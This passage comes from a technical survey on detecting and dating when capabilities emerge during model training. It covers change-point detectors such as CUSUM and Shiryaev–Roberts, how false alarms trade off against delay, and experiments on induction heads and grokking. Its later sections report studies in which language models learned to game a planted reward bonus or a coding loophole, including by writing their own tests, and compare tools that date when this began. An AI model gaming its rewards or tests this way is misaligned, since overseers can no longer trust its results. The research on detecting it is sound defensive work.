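The 2025 method requires knowing the distribution of scores before the change or making strong assumptions about it. The 2026 method instead assumes that the scores within each period are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. To test whether the change could have happened at checkpoint t, it ranks each score from t onward among the scores since t. If the change came later than t, the newer scores tend to rank unusually high or low. A similar test runs backward from t to look for an earlier change.

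The two tests give separate bounds, which could be more useful to developers than a single estimate. Developers can most safely return to checkpoints before the lower bound, which probably lack the capability, and can best study it in checkpoints after the upper bound, which probably have it. But exchangeability is a strong assumption for a training run. It fails if scores drift upward before the change, keep improving afterward, or share fluctuations across neighbouring checkpoints, and the bounds may then not have their stated coverage.

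### Measuring detection and dating together

A joint measure counts the runs in which the detector finds the change and estimates its time to within a set tolerance. *AdaFCP* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a measure to compare offline methods for finding changes in industrial sensor readings. Each simulated series had 160 curves, with a change after the 80th. *AdaFCP* reports the mean localisation error as a fraction of the series length, and the probability that a method declares a change and places it within eight curves (5% of the series length) of the true change.

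The two measures can rank methods differently. These results are for weak, localised oscillations, with 300 series for each method.

| Method | Mean error | Detected and dated within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFCP | 10.0% | 20.7% |
| Analytic path scan | 8.3% | 17.3% |
| Fourier projection, 21 functions | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Fully functional CUSUM | 11.3% | 2.7% |

Fully functional CUSUM had a smaller mean error than the Fourier method, but a much lower joint success rate. It rarely declared a change in these tests, and the mean error includes its best estimate of the time even when it declared none. The location of the change may also have affected the mean error. Every change was in the middle of the series, so a method whose estimates tended to fall near the middle would have had a small error even if it couldn't detect the change.

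For an online detector, the joint measure should also require T ≥ τ, because otherwise a false alarm shortly before the change could count as a success. The table applies this rule to detector A's ten runs, and the last column also requires an alarm within ten checkpoints after the change.

| Tolerance for τ̂ | Detected and dated | Also within ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2/10 | 1/10 |
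| 2 checkpoints | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| 4 checkpoints | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| 10 checkpoints | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Like the share of alarms that meet a deadline, this measure needs no invented values for false alarms or missed detections. But you can't tell from a success rate of 4/10 whether the other six runs had early alarms, late alarms, wrong dates or no alarm at all. The rate also depends on the tolerance, which the experimenter should choose before seeing the results. As with delay, a tolerance set as a fixed number of training steps or tokens makes a fairer comparison between runs of different lengths than one set as a percentage of the run.

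## How the three measures trade off

Raising a detector's threshold makes false alarms rarer and detections slower. For CUSUM, each extra checkpoint of delay multiplies the time between false alarms by roughly the same factor. The localisation error can improve even as the delay gets worse.

### The exchange rate for CUSUM

If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and their average moves from 0 to 1, the running total gains 0.5 per checkpoint on average after the change, as in the worked example. The scores in the invented series fit this description when their ten-point scatter is the unit. Starting from zero, the total takes about h/0.5 = 2h checkpoints to reach the threshold h.

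The 0.5 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, measured in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). It is the average evidence that one score from the new distribution provides against the old one. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and their mean shifts by κ, the divergence is κ²/(2σ²).

With an alarm threshold of h, CUSUM runs for at least eʰ checkpoints on average before a false alarm. Before the change, its total repeatedly climbs a little from zero and falls back. A climb reaches h only if its scores are at least eʰ times as probable under "capability present" as under "capability absent". Scores from the old distribution do this in a given climb with probability at most e⁻ʰ, so CUSUM needs at least eʰ climbs on average before one reaches h, and each climb takes at least one checkpoint. Flynn and Yoo state the same bound.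 According to the retrospective *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Lorden used a related idea when he analysed change detectors through one-sided hypothesis tests.

| Threshold h | Delay from 2h | Closer estimate of delay | Guaranteed run length eʰ | Closer estimate of run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7.3 | 55 | 340 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.3 | 148 | 940 |
| 7 | 14 | 13.3 | 1,097 | 7,000 |
| 8 | 16 | 15.3 | 2,981 | 19,000 |

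The closer estimates come from a standard approximation for normal scores. The figure 2h leaves out three effects on the delay that nearly cancel. The last score usually carries the total past h, which lengthens the delay, while the reset at zero and the convention that an alarm at τ has zero delay both shorten it. The bound eʰ is low by a factor of about six because most climbs last several checkpoints and a total that reaches h usually overshoots it. Flynn and Yoo also give an upper bound on the worst-case delay, which for these scores is 2h + 4.2, or about 14 checkpoints at h = 5.

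Combining the two formulas gives a delay of about log(average run length)/0.5. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 checkpoints to the delay, and making them half as frequent adds 1.4. These increases are small, but they depend heavily on the size of the improvement. If the average rises by only half a standard deviation, each score provides a quarter as much evidence, and a tenfold reduction in false alarms adds 18 checkpoints. Xie and colleagues plotted this trade-off for a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, and the slope of their curve agrees with the theoretical increase of about 8 observations for a tenfold reduction.

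### What CUSUM's optimality assumes

Xie and colleagues report a lower bound on detection delay of log(average run length) divided by the divergence, which holds for every detector in the limit of very long run lengths. Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches this bound in that limit. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) recounts that Moustakides, in *Optimal stopping times for detecting changes in distributions* (1986), then proved that CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay, in Lorden's sense, for any required average run length, not only very long ones.

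The theorem assumes independent scores, known distributions before and after the change, and a change that is immediate and permanent. An error in the assumed "after" distribution is easy to overlook. Suppose the average rises to 28 instead of the assumed 30. Each score then adds 0.3 on average instead of 0.5, and the delay at h = 5 grows from about 10 checkpoints to about 17. The average run length stays the same because it depends only on the scores before the change, so a developer who tested the detector only on negative runs wouldn't notice the error.

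*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* points out that the usual criteria may be inappropriate for a temporary change if an alarm raised after it ends is as bad as no alarm. A capability that a model gains and then loses during training would be such a case.

CUSUM is also optimal only for worst-case delay. The main alternative, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up the evidence for every possible starting point of the change, while CUSUM uses only the starting point with the most evidence. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for a measure of average delay. It also cites an earlier analysis of a continuous-time version of the problem, in which CUSUM did better when the change came at the very start and Shiryaev–Roberts did better when it came late. A capability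 that emerges after a long period without change resembles the late case.

### Fixing the false alarm probability instead

For a training run of known length, developers will usually want to limit P(T < τ). The conversion rule from the section on false alarms replaces the average run length with Δ/α, where Δ is the number of checkpoints before the change and α is the allowed false alarm probability. In this example the delay is then about

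2 · log(Δ/α).

With 99 checkpoints before the change and α = 5%, this gives a delay of 15 checkpoints. The estimate is high because it uses the pessimistic bound eʰ. A constant threshold of about 5.7 meets the 5% limit and reduces the delay to about 11 checkpoints. If a developer doesn't know how long the run will last and uses Huang and Veeravalli's rising threshold, the threshold reaches about 13 by the time the evidence has built up. The delay is then about 26 checkpoints, so not knowing the run's length adds about 15 checkpoints compared with the constant threshold.

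Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same logarithmic kind. If a detector's probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, and α is small enough, its mean truncated delay in the worst case is at least

(σ²/4κ²) · log(1/α).

For a shift of one standard deviation and a one-in-a-million limit on false alarms, the lower bound on delay is only 3.5 checkpoints. The bound is loose, but it shows that any detector's delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the inverse of the false-alarm limit.

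Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the trade-off for the same shift, from an average of 0 to an average of 1. They used Shiryaev's detector, described below, and a random change time with a mean of 100 observations.

| Pre-change false alarm probability | Mean truncated delay |
|---|---|
| 12.2% | 6.9 |
| 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.056% | 18.6 |
| 0.00056% | 27.6 |

Lowering the false alarm probability from 0.56% to 0.056% adds 4.7 checkpoints of delay, and each of the next two tenfold reductions adds about 4.5. The rule of 4.6 checkpoints per factor of ten works well here, even though these probabilities are far from the theoretical limit.

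When a detector has to learn the old average from the run itself, a stricter limit on false alarms can cause missed detections instead of longer delays. Yu and colleagues' detector learns the average this way, and needs Δκ²/σ² to be large compared with log(Δ/α). If the capability emerges too early or the improvement is too small, then with probability at least 1 − α the detector never raises an alarm.

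### A stricter detector on the same ten runs

Detector B is detector A with the threshold raised from 4 to 8. It is not the hypothetical B from the section on dating emergence, which raised each alarm five checkpoints later. The true change is again at checkpoint 100 in every run.

| Run | A: alarm | A: estimate | B: alarm | B: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 55 | 112 | 98 |
| 2 | 91 | 88 | 107 | 101 |
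| 3 | 103 | 99 | 109 | 99 |
| 4 | 104 | 101 | 111 | 101 |
| 5 | 106 | 100 | 113 | 100 |
| 6 | 108 | 97 | 116 | 97 |
| 7 | 110 | 102 | 119 | 102 |
| 8 | 115 | 104 | 126 | 104 |
| 9 | 121 | 100 | never | none |
| 10 | never | none | never | none |

In run 9 the improvement is slight. A lucky stretch of scores takes the total past A's threshold, but it never reaches B's.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
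|---|---|---|
| Runs with an early alarm | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| Missed detections | 1/10 | 2/10 |
| Mean truncated delay, a miss counted as 100 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| Mean localisation error, runs with an alarm | 7.6 | 1.75 |

B has no false alarms, and its dates look four times as accurate, but its delay is almost twice as long as A's. More than half of the extra delay comes from run 9, where A took 21 checkpoints to detect the change and B missed it, which counts as a delay of 100.

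A and B date a change equally well when both raise a correct alarm, as they do in runs 3 to 8. Their estimates in those runs are identical, with a mean error of 1.8 checkpoints. B's advantage in timing error comes from runs 1 and 2, where A raised an alarm and dated a change before one had happened. By waiting, B avoided those two false alarms and later dated the real change to within two checkpoints.

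The estimates agree in the other six runs because both detectors date the change from the last time the total was zero. A higher threshold delays the alarm, but it changes the estimated date only if the total falls back to zero after crossing the lower threshold. This is rare at a threshold of 4, but its probability could be as high as 37% at a threshold of 1. Raising a very low threshold can therefore also improve the dates of correct alarms, but raising it beyond about 4 improves them little.

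### One cost for both errors

To choose between A and B, a developer has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a checkpoint of delay. Shiryaev's formulation puts both into one cost:

P(T < τ) + c · E[(T − τ)⁺].

Here c is the penalty for one checkpoint of delay as a fraction of the penalty for a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee weight the false alarms instead, by 1/c. They use the combined penalty to minimise the delay under a fixed limit on false alarms, since a suitable weight leads to the same detector.

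Truncating the delay at zero makes sense in this formula because the first term penalizes early alarms separately. A run with a false alarm has a loss of 1, and any other run has a loss of c for each checkpoint between the change and the alarm.

Detector A's total penalty is 0.2 + 16.7c and detector B's is 31.3c, where c is the penalty for one checkpoint of delay as a fraction of the penalty for one false alarm. The two totals are equal at c = 0.2/14.6, or about 1.4%. A is the better choice if c is higher than that, which means a false alarm is less bad than about 73 checkpoints of delay.

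A third option is to raise the alarm at checkpoint 1 in every run, which always gives a loss of 1. This is lower than A's loss when c exceeds 0.8/16.7, or 4.8%. If delay is that harmful, the developer should pause the run and test the model thoroughly straight away rather than wait for either detector.

These break-even points depend on the penalty for a miss. If the runs ended at checkpoint 150, a miss would count as 50 and the break-even point between A and B would be 2.1%. In runs of 1,000 checkpoints it would be 0.2%, because B's extra miss would then dominate the comparison. The first term is also very uncertain with only ten runs, because the difference between two early alarms and none could easily be luck.

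Shiryaev found the detector that minimises this cost when the distributions are known and a change that hasn't happened yet is equally likely to come at each new checkpoint. After every score, the detector updates the probability p that the change has happened. Stopping now gives a false alarm with probability 1 − p, while waiting adds c to the cost with probability p, plus any later costs. The best rule is to stop as soon as p passes a fixed level. If that level is 95%, the false alarm probability is at most 5%.

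The assumption about timing doesn't fit every training run. Howe's thirty models all acquired their capability in the same fairly narrow part of training, so an alarm long before that period deserved much more suspicion than one during it. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the detector is still close to optimal for other distributions of the change time when the allowed false alarm probability is very small.

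### More questions per checkpoint

A higher threshold buys fewer false alarms with delay. Better data can reduce both. If a model's accuracy moves from 20% to 30%, one independent question yields on average

0.3 · log(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.028 nats.

The evidence from separate questions adds up, so a larger test reaches the threshold sooner.

| Questions per checkpoint | Evidence per checkpoint (nats) | Checkpoints to reach h = 7 |
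|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 250 | 7.0 | 1 |

The detector needs about 250 answers from the improved model in every row. Developers can collect these in a few large tests or many small ones. If they save checkpoints twice as often and ask half as many questions at each, the delay in training steps stays about the same and they can date the change more precisely. However, the guaranteed average run length of eʰ checkpoints covers half as many steps. To restore the original number of steps, they have to raise h by 0.7, which takes about 25 more answers.

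The choice of questions matters as well. A rise from 1% to 11% is also ten percentage points, but it yields about 0.17 nats per question, six times as much as a rise from 20% to 30%. Questions that a model can hardly ever get right by guessing therefore make a much more efficient test than multiple-choice questions with five options. (More questions don't remove fluctuations in the model itself from one checkpoint to the next, which affect all the answers together.)

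Most of the testing budget goes to checkpoints before the capability emerges. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) builds on a formulation that limits the average number of observations taken before the change and lets the detector decide when to take them. A developer could apply this idea by running a short test while the total stays near zero and the full test once the total starts to climb.

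### Consecutive crossings and windows

Many monitors raise an alarm only after several high scores in a row. This reduces false alarms, but when the scores are independent and normal, other rules can do so with less delay. The three rules below all have an average run length of about 520 checkpoints in the invented series. The delays assume that each rule restarts at the change.

| Rule | Mean delay |
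|---|---|
| One score above 49 | 33 |
| Five scores in a row above 25 | 16 |
| CUSUM with h = 4.4 | 8 |

Changing how many scores in a row the rule requires, while adjusting the bar to keep the same average run length, doesn't bring the delay below about 16. The rule is slow because one low score resets the count to zero, however strong the earlier evidence was, and because a score of 26 counts as much as one of 45.

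Waiting for confirmation makes more sense when some scores are simply wrong. A grading bug that reports a score of 90 would add 6.5 to the CUSUM total and set off detector A by itself. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, study detectors for data in which up to a share ε of the observations can come from any distribution at all. If the shift is too small compared with ε, no detector can find it reliably. For moderate shifts the delay still grows with log(Δ/α)/κ², as it does with clean data. For very large ones it stops shrinking, and levels off at the order of

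log(Δ/α) / log(1/ε).

A detector has to wait until wrong scores become too unlikely an explanation for what it has seen, and k wrong scores in a row have a probability of about εᵏ. With 1% of scores wrong, 99 checkpoints before the change and α = 5%, the formula gives 1.65. Roughly two extreme scores are then enough to raise an alarm, and no detector should raise one after a single extreme score.

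Another common design averages the last w scores and raises the alarm when the average is far enough above the old level. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 standard deviations of that average, and the scores improve by one standard deviation of a single score. With a window of 4, the average is expected to be only 2 of its standard deviations above the old level even when all four scores come from the improved model, so the alarm goes off only if noise pushes the average higher. With a window of 16, the expected average reaches the threshold after 14 checkpoints. With a window of 64 it takes 28, because old scores dilute the new ones for longer.

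The best window is about as long as the delay it produces, so a developer can't choose it without knowing the size of the improvement. Yu and colleagues avoid choosing a single length by checking windows of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on at the same time. The number of windows grows only with the logarithm of the run length, and they prove that the delay remains of the same near-optimal order.

### Comparing detectors on a curve

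A and B are two settings of CUSUM, so we can't tell from comparing them whether CUSUM is a good method. To compare methods, an experimenter can vary each method's threshold and plot the mean delay against the false alarm rate. One method is better than another if its curve is lower over the range of false alarm rates the user could accept.

In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) compares ways of detecting blocked rain gauges using activity monitoring operating characteristic curves, which plot delay against the false alarm rate for a given rate of missed alarms. Fixing the rate of missed alarms keeps a method from scoring better by missing the difficult cases. A blocked gauge reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading, and each false alarm can send a technician to a weather station unnecessarily.

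When a study reports only one point per detector, it should at least set all the detectors to the same false alarm rate, as Itkin did for detectors of invented text. Under the law for CUSUM, doubling the false alarm rate shortens the delay by about 1.4 checkpoints in the invented series, or 5.5 if the improvement is half as large. If one detector has twice the false alarm rate of another, a smaller advantage in delay may come only from that difference. Matching the rates on a handful of runs doesn't solve this, because the measured rates are too uncertain.

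A developer can also reach a point between A and B on the plot by choosing between them at random. Tossing a coin before each run gives a false alarm probability of 10% and a mean truncated delay of 24. A new detector with a false alarm probability of 10% and a delay of 26 would therefore be worse than tossing a coin, even though it would look like a sensible compromise between A and B.

### A measured case with planted changes

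*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures this trade-off in real training runs. The change was in the task instead of in a capability, and the experimenters made the change themselves, so they knew τ exactly. Two agents learned to cooperate by trial and error. A "speaker" saw the colour of the goal and sent a message, and a "listener" used it to move to the right landmark. Each run lasted 40,000 episodes. At episode 20,000 the experimenters changed either the landmarks' colours or which landmark earned the reward, with three random seeds for each kind of change.

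All three detectors monitored the return, which is the total reward in an episode, and used the same statistical test to compare recent values with slightly older ones. One applied the test to the raw returns, and another to an average of the last eight. The third, called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), first converted that average into a measure of how much it was varying. The delay in the table is measured from the change to the first alarm after it, regardless of any alarms before the change.

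| Change | Detector | Mean delay (episodes) | Mean number of alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Raw returns | 18,424 (1 of 3 runs detected) | 0 |
| Reward | Smoothed returns | 104 | 298 |
| Reward | PPR | 251 | 10.7 |
| Colours | Raw returns | 4,178 (1 of 3 runs detected) | 0.3 |
| Colours | Smoothed returns | 52 | 300 |
| Colours | PPR | 262 | 8.3 |

The smoothed-return detector has the shortest delays, but probably only because it raises so many false alarms. It raised about 300 in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. If those alarms were spread evenly, someone who started watching at a random moment would expect to wait about that long for an alarm even if nothing had changed. The detector's delays of 104 and 52 episodes are no better than that.

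PPR's result is more convincing. It raised an early alarm about once every 1,900 episodes in the reward runs and once every 2,400 in the colour runs, so delays of around 250 episodes are much shorter than random alarms would produce. At those rates, three random delays would have an average this low less than 1% of the time for either kind of change.

The reported means and standard deviations imply that PPR raised at least one early alarm in every run. Its pre-change false alarm probability is therefore 6/6 and its truncated delay is zero in every run. The same is true of the smoothed-return detector. PPR could be useful to someone who checks each alarm and continues the run, with about ten needless checks in 20,000 episodes, but it would be useless for stopping a run at the first alarm. The study doesn't measure localisation error.

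In the colour runs, adjusting one of PPR's settings traded delay against early alarms, but changing the smoothing window did not. The first setting controls how strongly the latest change in the average counts. Lowering it from 0.667 to 0.5 cut the delay from 262 episodes to 142 but raised the early alarms from 8.3 to 44.3, and raising it to 1 removed every alarm, including the correct ones. For the smoothing window, averaging five returns instead of eight lengthened the delay to 674 episodes and raised the early alarms to 21.3, while averaging ten lengthened the delay to 1,100 episodes without reducing the early alarms.

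With three seeds per setting, some of that advantage may be luck. The experimenters also chose the final settings for their balance of speed and stability, and the colour results come from the same three seeds as the comparison of settings, which would tend to make those results look better than they should. The reward runs used other seeds and gave similar figures, so that choice doesn't fully explain the result. But the delays in those runs had a mean of 251 episodes and a standard deviation of 196, and with that much variation, three runs are too few to estimate the mean precisely.

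## Experiments that watch one model during training

In the experiment with the speaker and the listener, the experimenters changed the task themselves. In the five studies in this section, the change arises from training, when a model learns to continue repeated text, suddenly generalises, or starts to cheat on its reward. None of the five reports truncated delay, pre-change false alarm probability and localisation error together, and a limited literature search found no other emergence experiment that does. Only one, a study of cheating, reports any of the three as defined here. The other four measure how long before the event an alarm comes, how often a signal precedes the event, or how well a forecast made before training matches the outcome.

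### A warning before induction

Howe asked whether a signal inside a model can predict when that particular run will acquire induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. The thirty small models mentioned earlier have two layers each and learned an artificial language in which stretches of text recur at varying distances. Howe dates the event by the copy advantage, which measures how much better a model predicts a random sequence when the sequence repeats. Induction counts as present once the copy advantage reaches 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. (Howe first set τ at half of each run's best score, and dropped that rule after a late outlier spoiled it.)

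Howe's detector measures previous-token attention, which induction depends on. To continue "A B ... A" with B, a model has to store at B the fact that A came before it. An attention head in the first layer does this by attending to the previous token, and it forms before induction does. The alarm goes off when the previous-token attention score reaches 0.10.

In all 30 runs the alarm came before induction, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training time. The alarms also came in nearly the same order as the emergences, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). The equations that Aoyama and colleagues fitted can't order these runs, because they predict the same emergence time for every run with the same settings. The emergence times didn't vary much, though. The latest was 1.31 times the earliest, barely above the ratio of 1.3 that Howe had required in advance.

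For comparison, Howe tried a rule that raises the alarm when the training loss falls below 2.077, a threshold chosen with hindsight to make the rule perform as well as possible. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the alarm came 25 steps after the event. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone and calls this a mistake, because a rule that detects each event only as it happens can still rank the runs perfectly.

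If the precursor alarms are scored as detections, all 30 are early, so the pre-change false alarm probability is 100% and the truncated delay is zero. A developer who wants to know that induction has emerged would do better with the loss rule, because its typical alarm is much closer to the event. Howe's experiment gives the lead time and the share of negative runs with an alarm.

The alarm can also be used to predict when induction will emerge. Howe measured the usual gap between alarm and emergence in 15 of the runs, then forecast that induction would emerge between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm in each of the other 15. All 15 forecasts were correct. The midpoint of the interval was therefore never off by more than 150 steps, while emergence times across all 30 runs spanned 1,750 steps. This error resembles a localisation error, except that the forecast is made before the event.

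### Runs in which induction cannot form

Howe's first negative runs were an easy test for the detector. In the ten runs without repetition in the training text, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061, so there was nothing to trigger the detector. Howe had predicted that the precursor would form anyway and cause false alarms. But in a language where only the current token affects the next one, attending to earlier tokens doesn't help the model predict unless the text repeats.

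Howe therefore designed a second language, in which the right prediction also depends on the previous token, so that previous-token attention pays off by itself. This is the language of the ten blocked runs mentioned earlier, in all of which the simple detector raised a false alarm. The alarms came between steps 650 and 4,400. (Two earlier attempts at such a language had failed. Models couldn't learn the first one at all, and the second had so much else to learn that induction didn't form in time.)

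The repaired rule, which also requires a signal from a gradual measure of copying behaviour, gave no false alarms in these runs. That measure isn't reliable alone either, since it briefly gave false signals in two of ten runs. In ten runs of the same language where induction could form, the alarm had a median lead of 1,900 steps and put the runs in the correct order.

Howe reports no false alarms in 33 negative runs, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 8.7% if the runs are independent. However, this total mixes easy and hard cases. Only ten of the runs come from the language on which the simple rule failed, and those ten alone allow a rate of up to 26%. The other 23 come from a few configurations in which the simple rule gave no false alarms either, so they add little evidence that the repair works.

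### New settings for the same detector

Howe then finalized the simple rule and its forecast interval, recorded both in a public code repository, and applied them once to each of two sets of runs with new settings.

| Runs | Median lead (steps) | Event inside the interval | Negative runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings, held-out seeds | 975 (all 30 runs) | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
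| Wider network, less repetition | 1,012 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language, original network | 988 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The interval was meant to cover 90% of runs, and 34 out of 35 is consistent with that. It held up partly because the new settings hardly affected how long induction took to emerge. But when Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and event became 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples in each update made it 2.35 times as long. A forecast of 825 to 1,125 steps would have been far too early in both cases.

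Across 80 runs with various settings, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the event. The median was 84%, and every run was between 74% and 90%. Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and tested it on five runs at another learning rate. The event fell within the interval in all five.

The proportional interval is a much weaker prediction, however. After an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed rule gives an interval of 300 steps, from 6,325 to 6,625. The proportional rule gives one from about 6,100 to 7,480, which covers about three quarters of the range of emergence times in the original 30 runs. The ratios in the five test runs were all between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower interval might work, but five runs are too few to establish that.

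Howe also checked public checkpoints from three families of language models. The precursor appeared before induction in all seven series. But the five Pythia series all acquired induction at the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, so they can't show whether the precursor distinguishes runs that will learn early from runs that will learn late.

The study is a preprint by a single author, who registered the predictions in the project's own repository instead of with an outside body. It covers one capability, and earlier research had already identified its precursor. For most of the capabilities that developers worry about, nobody knows which precursor to watch for.

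### When the training method changes

Howe developed these tests on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, generalises to new ones. The collection has 466 runs on modular arithmetic and on recognising handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe changed the training, which moved the time of generalisation by a factor of up to about 100.

On the digit task, a detector that combined several signals warned of generalisation a median of 10,400 steps ahead, or 60% of the delay before generalisation, with no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. It avoided false alarms partly by checking the overall size of the network's weights, which normally tracks progress towards generalisation. Howe then tried the detector on runs in which altered training held the weights at a size where ordinary runs never generalise. These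 networks still generalised, but the detector gave much less advance warning.

A simpler probe, which tested only for the content that the network was learning, still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning on the altered runs. However, it raised false alarms more often when runs that would never generalise resembled runs that would. The features that suppressed false alarms were therefore the ones that failed when training changed. More negative runs would not have exposed this failure, because a detector that has stopped responding raises no false alarms. Developers who change a training recipe therefore need new runs in which the capability emerges, as well as negative runs.

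Howe recovered most of the warning time by combining the simple probe with a range of acceptable weight sizes, taken from earlier experiments instead of fitted to the new data. The combination gave 12,400 steps of warning on the altered runs and missed none of them.

Other attempts failed. On modular arithmetic, no detector kept false alarms within Howe's 5% limit, because the blocked runs appeared to make more progress than successful runs did before generalising. Another signal, which didn't need labelled answers, gave 34,200 steps of warning in a first validation but then raised false alarms on new negative runs. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the altered training.

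### Dating the start of reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such a flaw while training a four-billion-parameter model. They rewarded answers that another model graded highly, and added half a point if an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus.

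This is the onset of a behaviour, but the model mostly had the ability from the start. When Wang and colleagues asked it directly to produce the rewarded features, it produced three of the four kinds in at least 95% of attempts and the fourth, a rigid three-part format, in 66%.

Because the bonus was separate from the ordinary grade, the researchers could see when the two diverged. They define hacking as having begun when, at the same step, the average reward exceeds the ordinary grade by at least a set margin (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 points) and the planted feature appears in at least a set share of the highest-scoring answers (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%). Each of the 12 pairs of thresholds gives a candidate onset. The reference onset is the most frequent candidate, and the reference interval runs from the earliest candidate to the latest.

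The width of the interval shows how gradual the onset was. In one run on medical questions, it spanned 4 steps, from 91 to 95. In the run that rewarded the three-part format, it spanned 142 steps, from 301 to 443, and the reference onset was step 301.

Wang and colleagues then built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model that searches the training log for a shortcut and estimates when it began. It has access to the prompts, answers and total scores but not the separate bonus. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on several models. The table gives mean errors in training steps over the six runs. The middle column is recalculated from the published estimates, with the latest candidate as τ.

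| Detector | Error from the reference onset | Error from the latest candidate | Distance outside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 20.0 | 20.7 | 1.8 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 27.8 | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 33.0 | 30.7 | 13.3 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 44.8 | 20.8 | 14.3 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 45.7 | 66.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 70.0 | 76.7 | 54.8 |

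The first column gives the localisation error as defined here. By that measure, the first version of RHDA is more than twice as accurate as Claude Code with Sonnet, but the two are level when τ is the latest candidate. Most of the difference comes from the run with the three-part format, where RHDA put the onset at 383 and Claude Code with Sonnet put it at 437. Both estimates lie inside the interval, so neither adds to the error in the last column. RHDA still has a clear lead in that column, although there are only six runs.

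Two simpler monitors judged samples from 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing early and late answers. Each missed the hacking in three of the six runs. In the other three, their mean errors were 72 and 100 steps, compared with 34 steps for the first version of RHDA in the same runs.

The published estimates are also averages over repeated trials, which hides how much the estimates vary from trial to trial. In four of the runs, repeated estimates typically differed from their mean by about 8 steps for the first version of RHDA and by about 160 steps for one of the simpler monitors.

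A detector can also recognise hacking but date its onset very badly. An exploratory version of RHDA, which compared only the beginning and end of one run, correctly reported the shortcut but placed its onset at the last step, 631, when the reference onset was step 116.

All these detectors were run on the log after training had finished, so they have no alarm time, and the study can't provide a delay or a pre-change false alarm probability. It also doesn't report the share of runs without hacking that triggered an alarm, because Wang and colleagues scored the detectors only on the six runs with hacking. Scoring RHDA on the two runs in which the model never exploited the bonus could have given a first indication of how often it falsely reports hacking.

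### Predicting the onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict reward hacking before a run begins. Their models learned to solve programming problems in an environment with a loophole, such as letting the model write the test that checks its solution. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts use the loophole. If a run never reaches that level, they record its onset as the last step of training.

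For each programming problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that an attempt is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is neither. At each step it draws some attempts at random and updates the probabilities, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. Deng and colleagues fitted these effects to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then simulated 100 runs for each of eight new training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe.

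The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. For one recipe, the error was exactly zero, and so was the error of a prediction based on real runs of that recipe. This would happen if hardly any runs of that recipe reached onset, since the predicted and real medians would then both equal the last step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%.

Predicting a recipe's onset from five real runs of that recipe gave an average error of 23.5% over all eight recipes. The simulator probably has an advantage because a median of 100 simulated runs is less affected by chance than a median of five real ones. The two methods were almost equally good at predicting the early end of the distribution, which matters most to someone who wants to stop training before hacking takes hold.

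The 11.3% figure compares medians over several runs, so it could be zero even if the prediction was badly wrong for every run, and it therefore isn't a localisation error. SimHack doesn't raise an alarm, so delay and false alarms don't apply to it. It is useful for choosing between training recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to pick four orderings of the training problems, and real training runs with these orderings reached onset 96.6% later on average than runs with four standard orderings.

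### Signals that come first

Several researchers look for internal changes that precede a capability and report how often the changes come first. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six models of 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. Billa counts a task as acquired at the first of three consecutive checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy. By this rule, the models acquired the task in 142 of the 144 combinations of model, task and level.

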